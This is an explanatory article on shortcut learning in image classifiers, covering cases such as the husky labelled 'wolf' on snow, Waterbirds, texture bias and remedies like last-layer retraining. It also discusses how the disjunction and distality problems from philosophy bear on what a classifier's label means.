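# Shortcut learning and what a classifier's label means: disjunction, correlated proxy or error

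## What a classifier's label is supposed to mean

Shortcut learning is a failure in which a machine learning system scores well on its tests by responding to something that merely accompanies what its developers want it to detect. Many of the documented cases involve image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) describes a classifier that was deliberately trained on pictures of wolves in snow and then labelled a husky standing on snow "wolf". That output could be a mistaken report of a wolf, a correct report of snow, or a correct report of "wolf or snow". Which description fits depends on what the label means, and philosophers of mind have argued for decades over how any state or symbol comes to mean one thing rather than another.

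### From pixels to a label

A computer represents a photograph as a grid of whole numbers. *Lecture 2* of a university course on deep learning (Farhadi and Pratt, 2026) gives the example of an image 800 pixels by 600, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue, each between 0 and 255. A classifier is a formula that turns those numbers into one score for each class and outputs the class with the highest score.

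In a linear classifier, the simplest sort, each class has its own list of weights, one for each number in the image. The program multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the products and then adds a constant. The lecture's example is a toy picture of four pixels with the values 56, 231, 24 and 2. The weights for "cat" are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0 and the constant is 1.1, which gives a cat score of −96.8. The dog score is 437.9, the highest of the three classes, so the output is "dog". Neural networks put many such steps in sequence, with simple non-linear functions in between, but they also take in numbers and put out scores. The word "dog" is a name that a person gave to one list of weights, and the arithmetic doesn't use it.

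Developers set the weights by training rather than by hand, because there is no obvious way to write down a rule for recognising a cat. They collect images that people have labelled, called the training set, start from random weights, and run an algorithm that adjusts the weights to reduce the classifier's errors on those images. They then test the classifier on labelled images that were not used in training, called the held-out test set, to check whether it has done more than memorise its examples. CIFAR-10, a dataset often used in teaching, has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes.

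Developers usually make the training and test sets by splitting one collection at random. Statisticians call the resulting test data independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) with respect to the training data, because both sets come from the same source in the same way. Such a test can reveal whether a classifier has only memorised its training examples, but it is poor at revealing whether the classifier relies on a pattern found throughout the collection. If every wolf in the collection stands on snow, every wolf in the test set does too, so a classifier that uses snow to identify wolves can still score well.

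### Shortcuts and spurious correlations

This weakness of i.i.d. testing is central to the standard account of shortcuts, *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020). The researchers trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers broke the link between shape and position, so it had been classifying by location.

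At least three rules fit the original pictures: go by shape, go by location, or count the white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. No i.i.d. test can distinguish these rules. That requires out-of-distribution (o.o.d.) data, which differ systematically from the training set. For instance, varying the size of the shapes would make the pixel-counting rule fail.

Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on the training data and on i.i.d. test data but fails on o.o.d. data. (A network that has merely memorised its examples has a different fault, since it already fails the i.i.d. test.) They also distinguish shortcut features, such as location, which help only on data like the training data, from intended features, such as shape, which also work elsewhere. They concede that which solution is the intended one is "clearly in the eye of the beholder".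 The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, a plain-language version of the same work, points out that location and shape were equally valid solutions under the conditions of training, so there was no reason to expect the network to use shape, the solution the researchers intended.

A spurious correlation makes a shortcut possible. In statistics, the term means a correlation that is not causal. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, give the example of tides and the brightness of the night, which vary together because the moon drives both. Brightness is still quite good for predicting tides, even though it doesn't cause them. Among the 65 machine-learning papers in their first round of reading, Bell and Wang found very few that used a causal definition. Researchers objected to a correlation because it was irrelevant to the task, it failed on new data,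 a human would not use it, or it did social harm. The objection about new data is the relevant one for shortcuts, so here a spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but need not hold where people use the system. The usual example is the link between grass and the label "cow", which fails when someone photographs a cow on a beach.

The target is what the developers want the classifier to detect, such as wolves. A cue is any input feature that the output depends on, intended or not. A conflict image contains either the target or the cue, but not both. If the cue is snow, for example, a husky on snow and a wolf on grass are both conflict images.

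Larger datasets have not removed the problem. Geirhos and colleagues doubted in 2020 that they would, because a bigger collection of photographs still shows most cows on grass. *SPELUNKA* (2026) describes vision-language models, which process pictures and text together, as still prone to spurious correlations. These models also name objects that are not in the picture, and *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) traces this partly to training data in which certain objects often appear against certain backgrounds.

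### Content and the possibility of error

So far we have discussed what a classifier's output depends on. Whether an output is *mistaken* is a further question. Philosophers call what a thought, sentence or symbol represents its content, and this content makes it true or false on a given occasion. A label token is one occurrence of a classifier's output for a class, such as "wolf" for one photograph. If label tokens have content, a token that occurs when its content does not hold is a misrepresentation.

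Many things carry information but cannot misrepresent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* contrasts the sentence "Colleen currently has measles", which can be false, with the spots on Colleen's skin. If spots of that kind indicate measles, then Colleen has measles. Philosophers call this natural meaning. Thoughts, like the sentence, can be false. For this reason, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) makes the possibility of misrepresentation one of its conditions for calling something a representation. The paper describes a hypothetical network that compares two shapes and almost always follows the correct procedure. When the network goes wrong, the paper says it is natural to describe part of it as misrepresenting the two inputs as the same, and suggests that this may help explain the wrong label.

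A simple account of content, on which a symbol means whatever causes it, has trouble explaining mistakes. Suppose dogs cause a certain brain state, so that on this account the state means *dog*. A fox seen far off or in poor light can cause the same state. Most people would say the person has mistaken the fox for a dog. But dogs and some foxes both cause the state, and nothing in these causal facts marks the dogs as the meaning and the foxes as the error. One could equally say that the state means *dog or fox* and that the fox triggered it correctly.

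Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, simplify the case by supposing that a perceptual belief occurs only when a dog or a distant fox causes it. Let B be the occurrence of the belief, X the presence of a dog and Y the presence of a distant fox. Some occurrences come with a fox and no dog, so Pr(X | B) is less than 1. Every occurrence comes with one animal or the other, so Pr(X or Y | B) equals 1. If the content is "dog or fox at a distance", the belief is never false. Beliefs with a further cause, such as a stuffed dog or a blow to the head, would not count as errors either, because the reasoning that put the fox into the content would put that cause in as well.

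Roche and Sober object to any theory on which misrepresentation is impossible, because people and animals constantly misrepresent things and a theory of content has to explain how. They don't mind if a few beliefs have contents that are never false. The disjunction problem is to explain why a symbol that either A or B can cause means A rather than "A or B". The name comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who pressed the problem in a 1984 paper, though Roche and Sober find its substance in Fred Dretske's work from a year earlier.

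Much the same problem arises for classifiers. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue for interpretability researchers, describes a classifier that outputs "cat" for a raccoon. The output is wrong by our standards because we wanted the classifier to pick out cats, but the information in its weights covers both the cats and that raccoon. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) conclude more generally that correlation between a network's internal state and a feature of the world cannot by itself settle what the state represents, because the state also correlates with many other things, including background conditions.

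A distant fox triggers the dog state because it looks like a dog. Snow looks nothing like a wolf, but it triggers the "wolf" label for a husky because it appeared with wolves in the training pictures. It is therefore tempting to say that the label meant *snow* all along, though nobody is tempted to say that the dog thought meant *fox*. On this reading, the label has proxy content, meaning that it represents the correlated cue instead of the target. The alternatives are the disjunctive content "wolf or snow" and the plain content "wolf", on which labelling the husky a wolf is an error. The three readings lead to different expectations about conflict images.

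A related difficulty, the distality problem, is to explain why a symbol means an object in the world and not a nearer link in the causal chain. A dog reflects light, the light forms an image on the retina, and the image sets off a brain state. The brain state depends on the retinal image at least as closely as it depends on the dog, so we need a reason why it means *dog* and not *retinal image of such-and-such a shape*. Roche and Sober use time to separate this from the disjunction problem. Dog and distant fox are rival descriptions of the same moment, while dog and retinal image are earlier and later stages of one process. Both problems arise for the wolf classifier. Even someone who settles on *snow* has to choose between snow on the ground and pale pixels at the bottom of the picture, and the classifier's makers described it as responding to snow "or light background at the bottom".

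### Meaning by convention and meaning without it

A quick answer to the husky puzzle is that the output was wrong. The developers used the English word "wolf" as the name of a class, and that word does not apply to huskies.

The quick answer is correct but incomplete, and it relies on derived meaning, which is meaning that people have given to a thing. By convention, a large red octagon at a junction means *stop* and the sign "%" means *percent*. *Intentionality* (Speaks, 2007) adds the examples of maps and fuel gauges. The position of a gauge's needle is about the petrol in the tank, and on a common view this is because of people's thoughts. Derived meaning is also easy to change. If the developers had typed "snow" beside the same row of weights, the output for the husky would have been correct, even though every number in the classifier would have been the same.

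A state has underived meaning if its meaning comes from its own causes or functions, without any such arrangement. Thoughts are the standard example, since people could think about stopping at a crossroads before anyone agreed on a sign for it. Causal theories of content are meant to explain this sort of meaning, and they face the disjunction problem because they can't appeal to a dictionary or a designer to settle what a state means. Whether anything inside an image classifier has underived meaning is disputed. In the dialogue about the raccoon, one speaker compares a language model's false statements to an error in Wikipedia, which misrepresents only by way of its readers. If a classifier's states do have underived content, that content could differ from the printed label. When the classifier labels a husky "wolf", the English word would then be false even though the state behind it correctly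 registered snow.

Someone who builds or buys a classifier can use derived meaning to record the husky as an error, but not to predict which new pictures will trigger the label, because derived meaning only describes what the developers wanted. A safety requirement such as "stop if there is a pedestrian" depends on that prediction. For example, NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), a notice from the US road safety regulator, clarifies a May 2024 rule that requires automatic emergency braking, including braking for pedestrians, on all new light vehicles.

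Engineers cannot simply write the intended meaning into the software. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) considers defining "pedestrian" in formal logic, in terms of legs, a torso, arms and a head. The definition is precise but does not help, because the program receives an array of pixels, and "leg" is as hard to define over pixels as "pedestrian". The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) finds a problem with a plain-language definition too. The dictionary's "person going on foot" does not match the intended meaning of the requirement, and the paper suggests writing "person" instead. It concludes that the dataset itself must count as part of the specification. This is reasonable, but it also makes the dataset's accidental features part of the specification.

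Suppose that nearly all the people in a training set were on marked crossings. If the classifier learns to apply the label "pedestrian" to both people and crossings, the car will brake for people but also at empty crossings, which is a nuisance and sometimes a danger to the driver behind. If it learns to apply the label only to crossings, the car will not brake for someone who steps out between parked cars. In both cases the braking software correctly follows its rule, which is to stop whenever the label is "pedestrian".

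## How training leads a classifier to rely on a correlated cue

A classifier can learn to label empty crossings "pedestrian" even when the training software works correctly. Training reduces the loss, a number that measures how badly the classifier's outputs match the labels, and any cue that helps predict the labels can reduce it.

### What the training objective rewards

Most classifiers turn their scores into probabilities. The usual loss for one image is −ln p, where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. The loss is 0.01 if p is 0.99, 0.69 if p is 0.5 and 3.00 if p is 0.05. The standard training objective, called empirical risk minimisation, is to choose the weights θ that minimise the average loss ℓ(θ; (x, y)) over every training image x with its label y (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019, *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*).

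Suppose one weight controls how much snow raises the score for "wolf". If a slightly larger weight gives the correct labels more probability on balance, the average loss falls, so the algorithm increases the weight. It adjusts a weight on the wolf's ears by the same rule, because the formula does not distinguish the ears from the snow behind the animal.

In an invented example, a developer has 200 training images: 95 wolves on snow, 5 wolves without snow, 5 huskies on snow and 95 huskies without snow. The classifier receives only two features. The presence of snow matches the label 95% of the time, and a noisy reading of the animal's shape matches it 90% of the time. Within each class, errors in the shape reading are independent of whether there is snow.

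Let s be +1 for snow and −1 for no snow, and let h be +1 for a wolf-like shape and −1 for a husky-like one. The classifier computes a score, a·s + b·h, and gives "wolf" the probability 1/(1 + e^(−score)). When the weights a and b are both zero, every image gets a probability of 0.5 and the average loss is 0.69. At that point, increasing a reduces the average loss at a rate of ½ × (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.45, and increasing b reduces it at a rate of ½ × (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.40, so training increases both weights.

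Snow appears behind 95 of 100 wolves and 5 of 100 huskies, so its presence multiplies the odds of a wolf by 19. A wolf-like shape multiplies them by 90/10, or 9. Because the two cues are independent within each class, the logarithms of these factors add. The best final weights are therefore a = ln 19, about 2.94, for snow and b = ln 9, about 2.20, for shape. Wolves and huskies are equally common, so the score needs no added constant.

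| Cues in the image | Wolves (expected) | Huskies (expected) | Score | Probability of "wolf" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow, wolf-like shape | 85.5 | 0.5 | 5.14 | 99.4% |
| Snow, husky-like shape | 9.5 | 4.5 | 0.75 | 68% |
| No snow, wolf-like shape | 4.5 | 9.5 | −0.75 | 32% |
| No snow, husky-like shape | 0.5 | 85.5 | −5.14 | 0.6% |

When the two cues disagree, the output matches the snow cue, because snow's 2.94 is larger than shape's 2.20. Shape changes the probability, sometimes by a lot, but never moves it across 50%. So although the score uses both cues, the yes-or-no output is the same as that of a classifier that uses only snow.

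This classifier is 95% accurate on the training images and gets all ten conflict images wrong. In a place where snow is equally common behind wolves and huskies, its accuracy is 50%. A classifier that used only shape would be 90% accurate in both places, but training would not select it because its average loss is 0.33, compared with 0.20 for snow alone and 0.12 for both cues. No rule that uses these two cues can be more than 95% accurate on images like the training set, so relying on snow is the statistically correct solution to the problem as the developer set it.

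### Why a network may rely on the easier cue

Snow was the more reliable cue in that example, but networks also rely on equally or less reliable cues if those are easier to learn.

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) joined pictures from two standard datasets, placing a handwritten digit above a vehicle. One class paired a zero with a car, and the other paired a one with a truck. The vehicles alone were nearly enough to tell the classes apart, since a network that saw only them reached 95.4% accuracy. Networks of four different designs trained on the joined pictures reached 100%. Their outputs hardly changed when the researchers swapped the vehicles at random, but were scrambled when the digits were swapped instead.

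Shah and colleagues call this tendency to use the simplest available feature simplicity bias. They define a feature as simpler if a decision boundary needs fewer straight pieces to make the best use of it. They made artificial data with 50 features per example. One feature needed only a single straight cut but was right 95% of the time, while the others were always right but needed more complicated boundaries. Networks trained on this data reached about 95% accuracy on new examples and fell to about 50% when the researchers scrambled the simple feature. Networks trained without the simple feature reached 100%. Including it therefore lowered accuracy even on test data from the same distribution as the training data, and a wide search over training settings did not fix this.

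One explanation is gradient starvation. The gradient is the set of slopes that the training algorithm uses to adjust the weights, and an image that the classifier already gets right with high confidence contributes little to it. In the wolf example, suppose the snow weight has reached 2.94 while the shape weight is still zero. The classifier now gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 on 190 of the 200 images. Increasing the shape weight would reduce the loss at a rate of only 0.076, down from 0.40 at the start. The shape weight would still grow eventually. If snow matched the label perfectly, the rate would shrink towards zero as the snow weight increased.

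Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, proved a version of this for an idealised network with two features whose learning is linked. Strengthening the stronger feature reduces the network's final response to the weaker one. They also trained a small network to separate two curved groups of points in a plane. When shifting the points slightly made the groups just separable by a straight line, the network used mainly the horizontal position and ignored the vertical one. Neither longer training nor several standard methods for preventing overfitting changed this.

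Spectral decoupling is a remedy that penalises large output scores, which stops the network from becoming extremely confident on the basis of one feature. The researchers tested it on coloured digits whose colour agreed with the label 80% or 90% of the time in the two sets of training images but only 10% of the time in the test images. Ordinary training gave 23.7% test accuracy and spectral decoupling gave 68.4%, compared with 73.0% for a network that saw only grey digits. The network trained with the penalty still learned colour but was less confident in it, so shape could outweigh colour. The researchers tuned all the methods with access to the test conditions, which a developer would not normally have.

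The coloured digits are weaker evidence that networks choose an easy cue over a better one, because colour was the better cue during training. In the dataset, 25% of the labels are deliberately wrong, so shape could predict at most 75% of them. To measure a preference for easy cues, researchers have to subtract the reliance explained by how well each cue predicts the labels.

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates a cue's predictivity, meaning how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, meaning how easily a network can extract it from the input. The paper compares each network's reliance on a cue with that of the statistically best classifier. In one experiment, every image contained a circle and a square, and the colour of each shape indicated the class. When both colours were right 90% of the time, a standard image network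 relied more on whichever shape covered more pixels. With the circle made four times as available as the square, the network relied too heavily on the circle even when it was the less predictive cue.

A background usually covers more pixels than the animal in front of it, which may help explain why scenery is such a common shortcut. In these experiments, the bias was small in linear classifiers and larger in deeper networks, and Hermann and colleagues proved a similar contrast for simplified two-layer networks. They also report earlier experiments by Hermann and Lampinen in which networks favoured one of two equally predictive features, typically the one that a linear rule could most easily recover before training.

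### Waterbirds

Much of the later research uses Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa and colleagues made by placing photographs of birds on photographs of land or water. The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. About 95% of the 4,795 training images have the matching background, and the smallest group is the 56 images of waterbirds on land.

An ordinarily trained network was 97.3% accurate on average but 60.0% accurate on the combination of bird and background it handled worst (its worst-group accuracy). It had labelled every training image correctly, including the 56 exceptions. Unlike the two-weight classifier in the wolf example, a large network has enough weights to memorise exceptions, so a perfect training score does not show that it has learned to classify images by the bird.

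Sagawa and colleagues then changed the objective to minimise the loss of the group whose average loss was currently highest, a method called group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation). With early stopping, it raised worst-group accuracy to 86.0%. Ordinary training with early stopping reached only 6.7%, so early stopping alone does not explain the gain.

Hermann and colleagues used the same kind of images to test whether the statistics alone could explain why classifiers rely on backgrounds. They kept the bird 99% predictive of the label and varied how predictive the background was. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on conflict images fell much further than it would have for the best possible classifier. Enlarging the birds, removing patches of background and removing the background's colour each raised accuracy on those images. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions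 of NTK* (2026) measured a shortcut's availability and found that it rose with the shortcut's correlation to the label, which makes availability harder to separate from predictivity. On Waterbirds, the same measure could not detect a shortcut that the network learned more slowly than the bird type.

A network trained to identify the background can learn to rely on the bird instead, so networks do not simply prefer backgrounds. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, reversed the task by making the background the target and the bird the unwanted cue. When the two matched in every training image, worst-group accuracy was 36.1%.

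### Last-layer retraining

A network that performs badly on waterbirds on land might never have learned what waterbirds look like, or it might have learned this but given more weight to the background. Kirichenko and colleagues distinguished the two possibilities by testing networks on images with the backgrounds replaced by plain grey. One network's worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%. For another, whose training images had contained no mismatched backgrounds, it rose from 38.4% to 94%. A network trained only on birds against grey reached 95.5%, so the other two had learned to recognise the birds almost as well.

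The score for a complete image was also close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone. The score in the wolf example adds up in the same way, so shape contributes to the total but snow can outweigh it.

The last layer of such a network is a linear classifier. Its inputs are features that the earlier layers compute from the pixels, 2,048 of them in the network used here. Kirichenko and colleagues kept the earlier layers unchanged and replaced the last layer with one fitted on a small set of held-out images, with equal numbers from every group. On Waterbirds, this took about 500 images and raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%. Average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2% because the background no longer helped as much on typical images.

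The network had already been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, before it saw any Waterbirds images, so some or all of its knowledge of birds could have come from there. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment without this earlier training, and also with ImageNet training alone. They did the same for CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which the task is to identify blond hair and only about 1% of the training images show blond men.

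| Training before the last layer was replaced | Waterbirds: worst group before | Waterbirds: after | CelebA: worst group before | CelebA: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then the dataset | 74.9% | 92.9% | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| The dataset only | 6.9% | 53.9% | 39.8% | 85.0% |
| ImageNet only | – | 88.7% | – | 73.1% |

Most of the useful features for Waterbirds evidently came from ImageNet. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, obtained a similar 88.2% without any Waterbirds training, and advised against using the dataset as the main measure of what networks learn. CelebA is better evidence, because a network that had seen only the biased dataset went from 39.8% to 85.0%. Ordinary training on biased images had therefore produced features that could identify hair colour among blond men.

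Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small network from scratch on coloured digits. When colour matched the class in every training image, the network's worst-group accuracy was 0%. Replacing its last layer raised this to 77.3%. The network's features therefore carried a good deal of information about the digits' shapes, even though its original output was useless for digits in unexpected colours.

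Izmailov and colleagues also used last-layer retraining to examine group DRO. On Waterbirds, ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 68.8% and group DRO gave 90.6%. After the researchers retrained the last layer of both networks, the ordinary network reached 91.1% and the group DRO network 90%. Group DRO had improved how the network weighted its features much more than it had improved the features themselves.

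These findings also qualify the experiments with digits above vehicles. Shah and colleagues looked at the networks' outputs under a perfect correlation. Kirichenko and colleagues also examined the internal features, and found that when the digit matched the class in 95% or 99% of the images, a new last layer could identify the vehicle nearly as well as a network trained without digits. Under a perfect correlation it did much worse, with about the same accuracy as a new last layer on a network trained only on the digits (61.4%), which suggests that the network trained on both halves had learned little about vehicles. Gradient starvation can therefore be nearly complete when an easy cue has no exceptions and the alternative is much harder to learn.

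These results give a reason to consider what a network's label means separately from what the internal states that produce it mean. A network may have internal features that distinguish waterbirds from landbirds even though its label depends on the water in the background. Even if the label means *water*, those features might not. However, a researcher's ability to recover the bird type from the features does not show that they represent it, because correlation alone does not establish what a feature represents.

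Later work suggests that last-layer retraining is both more effective and harder to use than it first appeared. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-Layer Retraining* reports that the method improved worst-group accuracy even when the held-out images came from the training set and had the same kind of imbalance. The paper proposed an explanation based on neural collapse, in which a network's features for each class bunch together late in training, but the experiments did not support it. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared several remedies, including last-layer retraining, using little data and very few conflict images. The most consistent remedy added altered copies of images to the training set to break the correlation. The validation set, which developers use to choose between versions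 of a model, had too few conflict images to make that choice reliable. Many of the methods also need someone to mark which images contain the cue, which developers cannot do until they know about the cue.

### Generative classifiers

The classifiers discussed so far are discriminative, which means they estimate the probability of a label given an image. A generative classifier instead estimates how probable the image is under each label, then uses Bayes' rule to find the most probable label. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, built one from a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise. To classify an image, they made many noisy copies of it, had the model remove the noise given each possible label, and chose the label with the smallest average error.

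Once a discriminative classifier can identify most waterbirds by the water, learning to recognize the bird does little to reduce its training error. A generative classifier is trained to model the whole image, so it still has a large error if it gets the water right but the bird wrong. On Waterbirds, with every model trained from scratch, the generative classifier had a worst-group accuracy of 79.4%, compared with 32.2% for a discriminative classifier trained in the ordinary way. It was also more accurate on ordinary test images, at 96.8% against 88.8%. On CelebA, its worst-group accuracy was 69.4%, compared with 50.5%, though its accuracy on ordinary test images was slightly lower.

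Li and colleagues looked for the reason by studying classifiers trained to identify toxic online comments. The gradient from comments that fitted the spurious correlation quickly fell to almost nothing for the discriminative classifier, as gradient starvation predicts, but did not fall for the generative classifier. Two other explanations had less support, since training a discriminative classifier to model the text as well did not help, and neither did using larger discriminative networks on images.

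A generative classifier would not solve the wolf problem described above. If it learned exactly how often snow and each shape occur with each animal, it would calculate the same odds of 19 and 9, and its output would still follow snow. Its advantage depends on the intended feature being more consistent than the cue. Li and colleagues tested this on artificial data with a cue that was right 90% of the time. A simple generative classifier put almost no weight on the cue when the intended feature had little noise. When they made the intended feature noisier, the generative classifier did worse than a discriminative one on both ordinary and shifted test data. The diffusion version also has to process each image many times for every possible label, which Li and colleagues say currently takes too much computation to be practical.

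## Snow, scenery and texture in photographs and road scenes

The husky labelled "wolf" comes from an experiment in which researchers created the shortcut on purpose. In other studies the shortcut was unintended, and it is often harder to tell which cue the classifier used.

### Huskies and wolves

*Why Should I Trust You?* tested whether people could spot a bad classifier. The researchers picked 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf stood on snow and no husky did. They then fitted a linear classifier to features from an early layer of Inception, a network Google had already trained on other photographs. Early layers respond mostly to simple local patterns such as edges and patches of colour, so this classifier was unlikely to learn a wolf's anatomy.

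On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light area at the bottom of the picture and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, pose or position.

The subjects were 27 graduate students who had taken a graduate course in machine learning. Each saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers, eight of which were correct. The classifier had mistaken a husky on snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with attribution maps, which marked the regions that most affected each classification, and answered the questions again.

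| Students who | Before the maps | After the maps |
|---|---|---|
| trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| named snow or the background as a cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The students who named snow at first had also guessed other patterns. The experiment had no comparison group that only looked at the photographs twice, so a second look may account for some of the change. Even so, ten students with relevant training had trusted the classifier after seeing both its mistakes.

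Sokol and Flach (2020), in *LIMEtree*, question what the maps show about snow. LIME, the method behind the maps, replaces regions of a photograph, each with its own average colour, and records how the output changes. The average colour of snow is off-white, so a region of "removed" snow still looks like snow.

Sokol and Flach tested how much the fill colour matters by giving the husky photograph to a complete Inception network. The network gave "Eskimo dog" a probability of 83%. When they filled all but one region with average colours, the probability was 77%. When they used black instead, it fell to 9%, and the top answer became "Siberian husky".

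This is a good reason to distrust the map, but a weaker reason to doubt that the classifier used snow. Replacing snow with something that looks like snow should make snow seem less important than it is, so the flaw doesn't explain why the map highlighted snow. Sokol and Flach also tested an ordinary Inception network rather than the deliberately bad classifier. That classifier's behaviour on the 60 photographs is better evidence about it, although the paper describes the pattern without giving counts.

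### Animals in unfamiliar places

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) studied a failure that nobody had deliberately introduced. They begin with a commercial image-tagging service that tagged cows in a pasture as "cow" with 0.99 confidence. For a cow on a beach, its five most confident tags included "water" and "seashore" but no animal.

For a larger test, Beery and colleagues used camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or motion. The background at each site changes little, and no photographer chooses the shot. They used photographs of 15 kinds of animal from 20 sites in the American Southwest. They trained a network on photographs from ten of the sites, then tested it on photographs taken at those sites on other days and at nine new sites.

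| Error rate | Familiar sites | New sites |
|---|---|---|
| Whole photographs | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Photographs cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

After cropping removed most of the scenery, the network's error rate was still more than twice as high at new sites as at familiar ones, so learned scenery may not be the whole explanation. Some background remains inside a rectangular crop, and new sites can also differ in lighting, camera type and viewing angle. In one failure, the network labelled a bobcat in an unfamiliar pose "raccoon". The mix of species was similar at the two groups of sites, so it probably doesn't explain the difference in error rates.

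When the researchers doubled the number of cropped training photographs from the same sites, accuracy at new sites rose only from 83.0% to 83.4%. The experiment therefore shows that the network depended on something particular to the training sites, but it doesn't identify what. Researchers still use the photographs to test how well wildlife classifiers transfer. *WildIng* (2026), for example, uses them alongside a second set from the African savanna.

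### Swapped backgrounds

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) measured the effect of the background alone by changing it while keeping the object the same. They took ImageNet photographs from nine broad classes, such as dogs, insects and vehicles, cut out each object and pasted it onto a background from another photograph. The new background came from the object's own class in one test set and from a randomly chosen class in another. Both sets contain the same cutting and pasting, so a difference in accuracy between them measures how much the network relied on a matching background.

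Random backgrounds lowered accuracy by 6 to 14 percentage points for networks trained on all of ImageNet and by 13 to 22 points for networks trained only on the nine classes. Xiao and colleagues found that neither finer classes nor more training images explained much of the difference between the two groups. Networks they trained on backgrounds with the objects removed still reached about 40% to 50% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing.

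In the paper's worst-case test, the researchers searched for a background for each object that would make the network output the background's class instead of the object's. They found one for 87.5% of objects. Some backgrounds worked on many objects, and the most effective one from an insect photograph made a network output "insect" for 52% of non-insect objects.

Networks with higher accuracy on ImageNet tended to be better at classifying backgrounds alone, but they also tended to lose less accuracy when the background was misleading. Training on images with randomly swapped backgrounds raised accuracy on such images by 17.3 points but lowered it somewhat on the original photographs. One would expect this drop if backgrounds carry real information about what is in ordinary photographs.

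Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, graded how poorly a background matched its object instead of comparing only matching and random backgrounds. They removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs and inserted others whose classes were related to the original object's class to varying degrees. They measured how closely two classes were related by comparing the weights that ten existing classifiers used for them. Accuracy fell for all 35 networks they tested as the classes became less closely related, by about 9 to 19 points from the most closely related pairs to the least.

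The result depends partly on this choice of scale. Bersch and colleagues found the same steady decline when they derived the distances from several independently trained vision networks, but not when they used distances between the words for the classes. The effect also varied with the scene. Accuracy usually fell as the mismatch grew when the background was natural scenery, but it rose with some other backgrounds, more often scenes associated with people.

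Bersch and colleagues also looked inside one vision transformer, a type of network that divides an image into patches and combines information from them. In some of its errors, many patches favoured the correct object but the final output did not. Reordering the network's top answers using the patches raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points on the images they analysed. These errors resemble those of the networks that had learned to recognise waterbirds but gave too much weight to the water. However, in most of the extra errors at greater distances, few patches favoured the correct object, so poor weighting of good evidence explains only some of the decline.

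### Shape and texture

An object's surface texture can also act as a shortcut. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which apply the same small filters across an image. They used style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 images in which shape and texture conflict. One has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant, and ResNet-50, a standard network, gave "Indian elephant" as its top answer.

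People and networks sorted these images into the same 16 categories. Among answers that matched one of the two cues, people's matched the shape 95.9% of the time, while ResNet-50's matched the shape 22.1% of the time and the texture 77.9%. Two of the other three networks in the main comparison also matched the texture far more often than the shape. The third, AlexNet, was closer to an even split, at 57.1% texture.

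Texture can be enough to do well on ImageNet. A network restricted to patches of 9 by 9 pixels cannot use an object's overall shape, yet its top five answers included the correct label for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs. Geirhos and colleagues repainted the whole training set in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. On this version, the small-patch network's top-five accuracy was only 10.0%. Training ResNet-50 on the repainted images raised the share of its decisions that matched an object's shape rather than its texture from 22% to 81%, so its preference for texture was not fixed by its design.

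Burgert, Stoll and colleagues argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) that the conflict images favoured texture. Style transfer carried over colour and pieces of contour as well as surface pattern, and it spread the second object's texture over the background, where there was no competing shape. The people in the original experiment answered by clicking icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have encouraged them to go by shape. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) also gives examples in which the supposed texture cue contains outlines.

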